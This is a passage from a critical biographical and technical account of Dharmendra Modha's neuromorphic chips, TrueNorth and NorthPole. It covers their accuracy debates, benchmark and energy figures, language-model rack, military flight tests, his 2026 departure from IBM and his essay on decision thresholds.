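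Modha next wanted to build a rack of 4,096 chips with a trillion synapses, running on about 4 kilowatts. Even this would have had only a hundredth of the synapses in DARPA's long-term target, while using four times the power he had hoped for.

### IBM Fellow and other honours

IBM promoted Modha to Fellow, its highest technical rank, on 3 April 2014, four months before it announced the TrueNorth chip. Modha noted in *IBM Fellow* (2014) that the company had appointed only 257 Fellows in 51 years. His favourites included John Backus, who led the development of the programming language FORTRAN, and Nathaniel Rochester, whom he cited for IBM's first simulations of the cortex. With the promotion, Modha became Chief Scientist for Brain-inspired Computing and remained senior manager of the cognitive computing group.

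*Science* made TrueNorth a runner-up for its 2014 Breakthrough of the Year. In 2016, R&D Magazine named Modha Scientist of the Year, an award for career accomplishments. R&D World's *Cognitive Computing Pioneer Honored as R&D Magazine's 2016 Scientist of the Year* (2016) cites mainly his leadership of the TrueNorth work. The TrueNorth project team also won the Misha Mahowald Prize for neuromorphic engineering that year. The prize's sponsor, iniLabs, made a camera that produces spikes and had worked with IBM on SyNAPSE.

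### LeCun's objection and the 2016 paper

Experts in neural networks doubted from the start that the chip could do useful work accurately, without which its efficiency would not matter. Eugenio Culurciello of Purdue University, who had helped develop a rival design, liked that the chip kept memory close to computation. But he said in *IBM Unveils a 'Brain-Like' Chip With 4,000 Processor Cores* (2014) that this would make no difference unless the chip could handle state-of-the-art problems. The video test had involved only five categories of object.

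Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, posted an objection to TrueNorth's spiking neurons within days of the announcement and repeated it the following year. *Machine Learning As a Fashion Industry* (2015) is a blogger's account of a talk at which he said that spiking approaches like TrueNorth's had done poorly on standard data sets and had beaten no existing benchmark. The blogger replied that LeCun's own networks had failed to beat benchmarks for two decades before they succeeded. This is a good reason to keep funding an unproven idea, but it doesn't show that the chip worked well.

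Part of the problem is precision. Conventional networks at the time used 32-bit numbers, while a spike is either there or not, and a TrueNorth neuron has only four weights to choose from. Rounding a trained network to fit makes it less accurate. *A New Learning Method for Inference Accuracy, Core Occupation, and Performance Co-optimization* (2016) describes the usual remedy, averaging the results over many spikes and many copies of the network, which takes time and uses up cores.

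Esser and colleagues found a way to avoid the averaging. They cite LeCun's early research but not his criticism, so their paper is a reply only in substance. They worked with convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image and then apply further filters to the results. Instead of training a normal network and rounding it afterwards, they trained it under the chip's restrictions from the beginning:

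- They divided the filters into groups small enough to fit on single cores.
- Every neuron had to output 1 or 0.
- Every weight had to be −1, 0 or +1. To get these three values, they sent each signal along two input lines, one that added 1 and one that subtracted 1, and switched on one connection or neither.

The standard training method, backpropagation, changes weights by tiny amounts, which is impossible when a weight has only three possible values. The team therefore kept a hidden, precise weight for each connection. Training adjusted the hidden weight, and the network used its rounded value. The neurons posed a similar problem, because an output that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful slope for backpropagation to follow. The team substituted an artificial slope that was steepest at the jump and fell to zero on either side. Training ran on ordinary graphics processors, and TrueNorth ran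 only the finished network.

The table shows the results for six of the eight data sets, with accuracy in percent. Speed and power are for one chip.

| Task | Best conventional result | Best TrueNorth network | One chip | Images or sounds per second | Milliwatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 91.73 | 89.32 | 83.41 | 1,249 | 204 |
| Objects, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 65.43 | 65.48 | 55.64 | 1,526 | 208 |
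| House numbers | 98.08 | 97.46 | 96.66 | 2,526 | 257 |
| German traffic signs | 99.46 | 97.21 | 96.50 | 1,615 | 201 |
| Speech or no speech | 95.00 | 97.00 | 95.42 | 1,539 | 26 |
| Speech sounds | 83.30 | 81.96 | 79.16 | 2,610 | 143 |

These results show that spiking hardware need not be slow to be accurate. The chip finished one classification per tick, without averaging, and the team found that this gave the best accuracy for a given amount of energy. The team had designed TrueNorth in 2011, before the revival of convolutional networks, and was surprised at how well such networks tolerated the chip's low precision.

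The reply is only partly successful on accuracy. All but one of the best TrueNorth networks in the table needed several chips, and the team ran these in simulation because it could not yet connect enough chips. On CIFAR-10, a real chip made twice as many errors as the best conventional network. The pictures were only 32 pixels square, and the comparison left out conventional results that used altered copies of the training images, a common way to raise scores. The power figures also exclude the first layer of filters, which turned each picture into spikes before it reached the chip.

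William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, made the harshest assessment in IEEE Spectrum's *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity* (2017). He said neuromorphic chips were "nowhere close on accuracy" and that their energy advantage disappeared after accounting for accuracy. Nvidia sells competing hardware, and "nowhere close" overstates the accuracy gap for house numbers and speech. But Esser and colleagues give no energy figures for the conventional networks, so their paper can't refute his claim about energy.

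### The 64-chip system and its users

IBM first put single chips on boards that researchers could use, and held a training camp for these users in August 2015. A year later, some of these early users presented their research at a conference in Vancouver, according to *Six TrueNorth Algorithms & Applications by IBM and Partners at WCCI* (Cassidy and Debole, 2016). In March 2016, Livermore and IBM announced a system with 16 chips on one board, working as a single network. *A Scale-up Synaptic Supercomputer (NS16e)* (Modha, 2016) lists 16 million neurons and 256 million synapses for the system, but the synapse count is for one chip, and 16 chips have about 4 billion.

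The largest system, the NS16e-4, combined four of these boards in one drawer. It had 64 chips, 64 million neurons and 16 billion synapses, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory ordered the first one. In *IEEE Computer Cover Feature — TrueNorth* (2019), Modha called it the largest neurosynaptic computer ever built. It had eight times as many neurons as his mouse-scale simulation of 2006 but a third as many synapses. DARPA's long-term target was 100 trillion synapses, about 6,000 times as many as the NS16e-4 had.

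In 2014 IBM was looking for commercial customers. By 2019, according to Frazzoli, TrueNorth had more than 200 users at over 50 institutions, mostly universities, government laboratories and corporate research centres. Users tried it on gesture recognition, robotics, mobile ultrasound and speech recognition, and IBM's demonstrations included a television that viewers controlled with hand gestures. Brian Van Essen's group at Livermore got neural networks to run on the chip, but he told IEEE Spectrum that choosing a suitable network and transferring it was still a challenge. Steve Furber, who led SpiNNaker, a rival project at the University of Manchester, said in the same article that nobody had yet shown a mass-market use in which any neuromorphic system beat the alternatives.

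## NorthPole, departure from IBM and a new company, 2015–2026

TrueNorth's successor, NorthPole, does not use spiking neurons. IBM announced it in October 2023, and TweakTown's *IBM unveils NorthPole AI chip is 4000x faster than TrueNorth* says it took eight years to develop. The team must therefore have started around 2015, while it was still building its larger TrueNorth systems.

### Why the team gave up spikes

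The most likely reason is accuracy. In the TrueNorth networks of 2016, the exact timing of a spike no longer mattered, so a spike was just a single binary digit, or bit. The obvious improvement was to allow more bits. NorthPole mostly works with whole numbers of 2, 4 or 8 bits, so a unit can pass on one of 4, 16 or 256 values instead of one of two. That makes it much easier to run a network trained in the usual way without losing accuracy.

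NorthPole does not use spikes, so it lacks one advantage of TrueNorth, whose cores used very little energy when no spikes arrived. NorthPole saves energy mainly by keeping data close to the circuits that use it, as TrueNorth also did.

In DefenseScoop's *What IBM's new AI-enabling, brain-inspired computer chips could mean for DOD* (2023), Modha said the chip borrows the brain's architecture, meaning how the brain stores, moves and schedules information, but none of its chemistry. He called the chip a "faint reflection of the brain in the middle of a silicon wafer". Because the resemblance is faint, the chip is hard to catalogue with other brain-inspired chips. *NorthPole*, a community guide's entry on the chip, lists "256 cores" in the field for the number of neurons and "224 MB on-chip SRAM", a type of memory, in the field for synapses.

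### How NorthPole runs a network

GlobalFoundries made the chip with a 12-nanometre process. It has 22 billion transistors, about four times as many as TrueNorth, on 800 square millimetres of silicon. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a grid of 16 by 16 cores, each with its own memory and circuits for computing, communication and control. Each core has 0.75 megabytes of memory, for a total of 192 megabytes. A separate 32-megabyte framebuffer holds data entering or leaving the chip.

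Before the chip can recognize what is in a photograph, the host computer loads the network's weights into the cores, where they stay. After that, the host needs only three commands: write the input, run the network and read the output. The photograph goes into the framebuffer and from there to the cores, which compute the first layer with the weights in their own memories, keep the results on the chip, and exchange whatever the next layer needs. After the last layer, the answer goes back to the framebuffer for the host to read. A graphics chip would repeatedly fetch weights and intermediate results from separate memory chips.

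The drawback is that the network has to fit in the chip's memory. At 4 bits per weight, 192 megabytes can hold at most 384 million weights, with no room left for anything else. Language models have billions, so the team cuts a large network into pieces and connects several chips, as RedShark News' *Exploring the NorthPole with IBM* describes. "We can't run GPT-4 on this," Modha said in 2023, in remarks that TweakTown reported, though he thought the chip could serve many of the models that businesses need. He added that it was only for inference, the running of networks already trained elsewhere.

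### The 2023 results

Modha's team described NorthPole in *Science* in October 2023. The main test was ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network whose roughly 25 million weights fit easily on one chip. NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per joule as Nvidia's V100, according to The Next Platform. The V100 is a graphics chip of nearly the same size, made with a similar 12-nanometre process. NorthPole processed five times as many images per joule as Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors and is made with a 4-nanometre process. The team also found NorthPole about 4,000 times faster than its earlier chip, TrueNorth, on a detection test.

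RedShark News also reports that NorthPole is a fifth of the V100's size. This can't be right, since the V100 has 21.1 billion transistors on 812 square millimetres. The figure probably refers to speed per transistor.

The V100 is the fairer comparison for NorthPole's architecture because the two chips used similar manufacturing technology. But the V100 was six years old in 2023, and hardware buyers would have cared more about the H100. NorthPole's designers made all these comparisons, using a network that suited their chip.

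The Pentagon had paid for much of the work, but Maynard Holliday, the assistant secretary of defense for critical technologies, told DefenseScoop that the previous administration had cancelled the funding before he returned to the Pentagon in 2021. The team told him it was close to finishing, and his department paid for a small production run in the United States. By October 2023 the Air Force Research Laboratory and Sandia National Laboratory were developing uses for the chip. Holliday wanted to put it in drones, in underwater vehicles and on soldiers, where it could, for example, identify a weapon by the sound of its firing without a connection to a distant computer. He hoped for one or two more versions and then volume production.

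### Language models

The team next turned to large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. The wait between tokens is called inter-token latency. In September 2024 Modha announced that a server with 16 NorthPole cards had run a model with 3 billion parameters (essentially its weights) at 28,356 tokens a second, with a latency below 1 millisecond for each user. He claimed that NorthPole had 72.7 times the energy efficiency of a 4-nanometre graphics chip in the low-latency range, and 46.9 times better latency than a 5-nanometre one in the high-efficiency range.

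These results apply to different situations, so no customer gets both benefits at once. A graphics chip is efficient when it fetches each weight once and uses it for many users' requests, but large batches keep every user waiting. When replies must be very quick, the batches have to be small, the graphics chip wastes energy, and NorthPole has its 70-fold advantage. Modha now gives the other result as 50 times lower latency "at the same energy efficiency". By his own account, then, a graphics chip uses no more energy per token than NorthPole when replies can be slower, so the case for NorthPole depends on how much the customer values speed.

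In November 2025 the team described a full rack, with 288 cards in 18 ordinary servers. It weighs 730 kilograms, uses about 30 kilowatts and needs only air cooling. Its main demonstration was Granite-3.3-8b-instruct, an open IBM model with 8 billion parameters, which takes up 84 cards in six servers. DeBole and colleagues explain how a token passes through them:

1. A processor in the first server splits the user's prompt into tokens and sends them to the first card.
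2. The first card performs the "attention" half of the model's first layer, which relates the current token to earlier ones. It uses notes on those earlier tokens, called the KV cache, that it has stored on the chip. The second card performs the other half of the layer.
3. The result, which is small, goes straight to the next card, or over a network cable if that card is in another server. The model has 40 layers, so this takes 80 cards.
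4. The last four cards work together to score the possible next tokens. The system picks one, sends it to the user and feeds it back to the first card.

The whole loop takes 2.8 milliseconds, or about 35 microseconds per step. Different cards process different users' tokens at the same time, so one copy of the model can serve many people at once. Each user needs a KV cache, so memory limits the number to 28 users with conversations of up to 2,048 tokens, or 14 with up to 4,096.

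The same rack can hold three copies of this model or 18 copies of the 3-billion-parameter one. The throughput and energy figures below are calculated from the team's numbers, assuming every copy is fully loaded.

| | 8 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in the rack | 3 | 18 |
| Cards per copy | 84 | 16 |
| Users per copy | 28 | 28 |
| Inter-token latency | 2.8 ms | 1 ms |
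| Tokens per second, whole rack | about 30,000 | about 500,000 |
| Energy per token | about 1 joule | about 0.06 joules |

The smaller model serves 18 × 28 users at 1,000 tokens a second each, or 504,000 tokens a second in total. At 30 kilowatts, or 30,000 joules a second, it uses about 0.06 joules per token. This energy figure is calculated, not measured directly. The team measured 10.0 kilowatts for one copy of the larger model and multiplied by three, and the smaller model's speed comes from the single server of 2024.

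The larger model has fewer than three times as many parameters but needs about 17 times as much energy per token. One reason is that it calculates with 8-bit numbers instead of 4-bit ones, which roughly halves the chip's speed. Another is that many cards sit idle. The team found that the cards stay busy if there are about as many requests in progress as there are steps in the line. With 28 users and some 80 steps, about two thirds of the cards must be waiting while the model generates text. More users would fill the gaps, but there is no memory for their caches. Keeping everything on the chip makes NorthPole fast, but it also makes it wasteful as models grow. A 120-billion-parameter model from OpenAI would need 440 cards in two racks.

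Low precision was less of a problem. The team used a method called SiLQ to retrain the 8-billion-parameter model to work with 4-bit weights. Modha (2025), in *Archives for September 2025*, explains that the model works with rounded numbers during training, as in the method for TrueNorth, and also learns to imitate the original, unrounded model. He put the extra training at less than 0.1% of the original. On 19 benchmarks the retrained model averaged 56.8, compared with 56.4 for the original. NorthPole can't train models, so the team did the retraining on eight Nvidia H100s, which took up to two weeks.

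IBM connected the rack to watsonx, its commercial AI platform, but in November 2025 the team still called the hardware a research prototype. By then the H100 was no longer Nvidia's newest design, so the ratios from 2023 and 2024 are of little use for judging how NorthPole compares with what a data centre would buy today.

### Flight tests

NorthPole has had some testing outside IBM, mostly for military use. The team had prepared for this with a module rugged enough for a vehicle or aircraft. Modha reported in 2024 that it could detect objects in 965 images a second while using 73.5 watts.

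MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, installed NorthPole on its Airborne Radar Testbed and flew it over Joint Base Cape Cod. Sensors on the aircraft took images of the ground, and the chip picked out test vehicles as fast as the data arrived. The laboratory's *NorthPole AI Processor Flight Testing* says the chip used "significantly less power than other commercial AI processors". This is useful support from people who did not design the chip, but the laboratory doesn't name the other processors, give any figures or date the flight. The same account appears in the laboratory's report for 2025, under *ISR Systems & Technology*, so the flight probably took place before 2026. Modha told the laboratory that the test had "opened entirely new ways of bringing AI inference to the edge", meaning to devices in the field.

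The connection with Lockheed Martin is much less certain. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes eight flights of the X-62 VISTA, a modified fighter. An infrared sensor tracked a live T-38 jet, and an AI agent used the data to fly the X-62 into position to intercept it, 27 times in all. Lockheed Martin does not mention NorthPole or IBM. Modha lists the announcement on his website under "Brain-inspired Computing" and "Collaborations", without saying what the chip did. (Oddly, his post is dated 15 July, almost three weeks before the announcement.)

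The Air Force's account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes two test programmes on the aircraft in April 2026. The 27 interceptions were part of HAVE HEAT, while HAVE HOLIDAYS included "further chip integration for advanced sensor exploitation". Kohler doesn't identify the chip. If NorthPole was on board, it may have been part of HAVE HOLIDAYS and unrelated to the interceptions.

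NorthPole also has competition for use on aircraft. Microwaves & RF's *Edge AI Platform Proves Readiness to USAF* reports that the Air Force flew SAKURA-II, an inference chip from EdgeCortix, as part of a mission system in a large exercise. That is closer to ordinary military use than a flight on a laboratory's test aircraft.

### The museum, the money and the new company

The Computer History Museum inducted TrueNorth in 2016 and NorthPole in 2024. It also interviewed Modha for its oral history collection and published the interview in 2025. His notice of the interview, *Computer History Museum Interview* (Modha, 2025), lists some of the museum's other interviewees, including Gordon Moore, Donald Knuth and John Backus.

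Modha says the project has received more than $225 million since 2008, mainly from the US Department of Defense. If he is right, about three quarters of it came after August 2014, when IBM's share of the DARPA money was about $53 million. He also reports more than 100 NorthPole users, while TrueNorth had 200 or more by 2019.

On 16 July 2026, exactly 22 years after he started the programme, Modha posted a farewell in which he thanked IBM, the defence department, his team and his old universities. He left the company that month. On 3 August he announced on his website that he was founder and chief executive of a "stealth startup". The announcement's text was "Nothing to see here." The startup is his third company, after the ones he started in 1990 and 2000. In late September he posted a link titled "Character and values, written at the founding", but his website still doesn't name the company,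 its product or its investors.

### His views on brains, computers and decisions

In 2013 Modha still saw brain-like machines as a complement to ordinary computers. In a video posted with insideHPC's *Cognitive Computing with the SyNAPSE Project* (2013), he compared ordinary computers, which process symbols one step at a time, to the left half of the brain, and said the machine he wanted to build would be more like the right half.

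NorthPole doesn't fit this picture very well, since it runs the same networks as a graphics chip and competes with it directly. By November 2025 Modha was describing his aims differently. He posted extracts from a *PNAS* article in which he said that his team was driven "not so much by neuroscience" as by "the intrinsic mathematical potential of the architecture". He had evidently made the same argument that May, when he discussed his design method on the Brains and Machines podcast episode *IBM Used Mathematics as Compass on Journey to NorthPole* (2025).

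He also told *PNAS* that "Architecture trumps Moore's Law," meaning that a better design can save more energy than smaller transistors. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. His 2023 results partly support this claim, because a 12-nanometre chip beat a 4-nanometre one. But they also imply that Nvidia had improved its chips about fivefold between the V100 and the H100, partly through smaller transistors.

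His latest essay is about decisions. Modha (2026), in *False Positives and False Negatives*, published on 6 October, distinguishes acting when one should not have (a false positive) from failing to act when one should have (a false negative). Better evidence reduces both errors. With the evidence fixed, being quicker to act only exchanges one for the other, and the right threshold depends on what each error costs. He gives a standard rule:

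act if p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Here p is the probability that acting is right, and the two Cs are the losses from a false positive and a false negative. If the loss from a missed opportunity would be nine times the loss from a failed attempt, it is worth acting when the chance of being right is above 10%. The losses can also change. If a decision can be reversed, the loss from a false positive is small.

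Modha applies this to organizations. A large company has much to lose and blames people for acting but rarely for failing to act, so it tends to be too cautious even when a decision is reversible. A startup has little to lose, and missing its chance is usually fatal. He doesn't mention his own move from IBM two months earlier.

One of his examples is missile defence, where he writes that a false positive may lead to annihilation, "and a false negative may as well". His formula is of little help there, because when either error could do enormous harm, the decision depends almost entirely on the quality of the evidence.

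Modha says he learned the lesson from making chips. Sending a design to the factory is irreversible, and a mistake means losing "a year and the budget". He advises checking the design until a mistake would be survivable and then committing. He calls this an example of changing the consequences of an error. That seems wrong, because checking makes a mistake less likely but doesn't reduce the time and money lost if the chip still fails.
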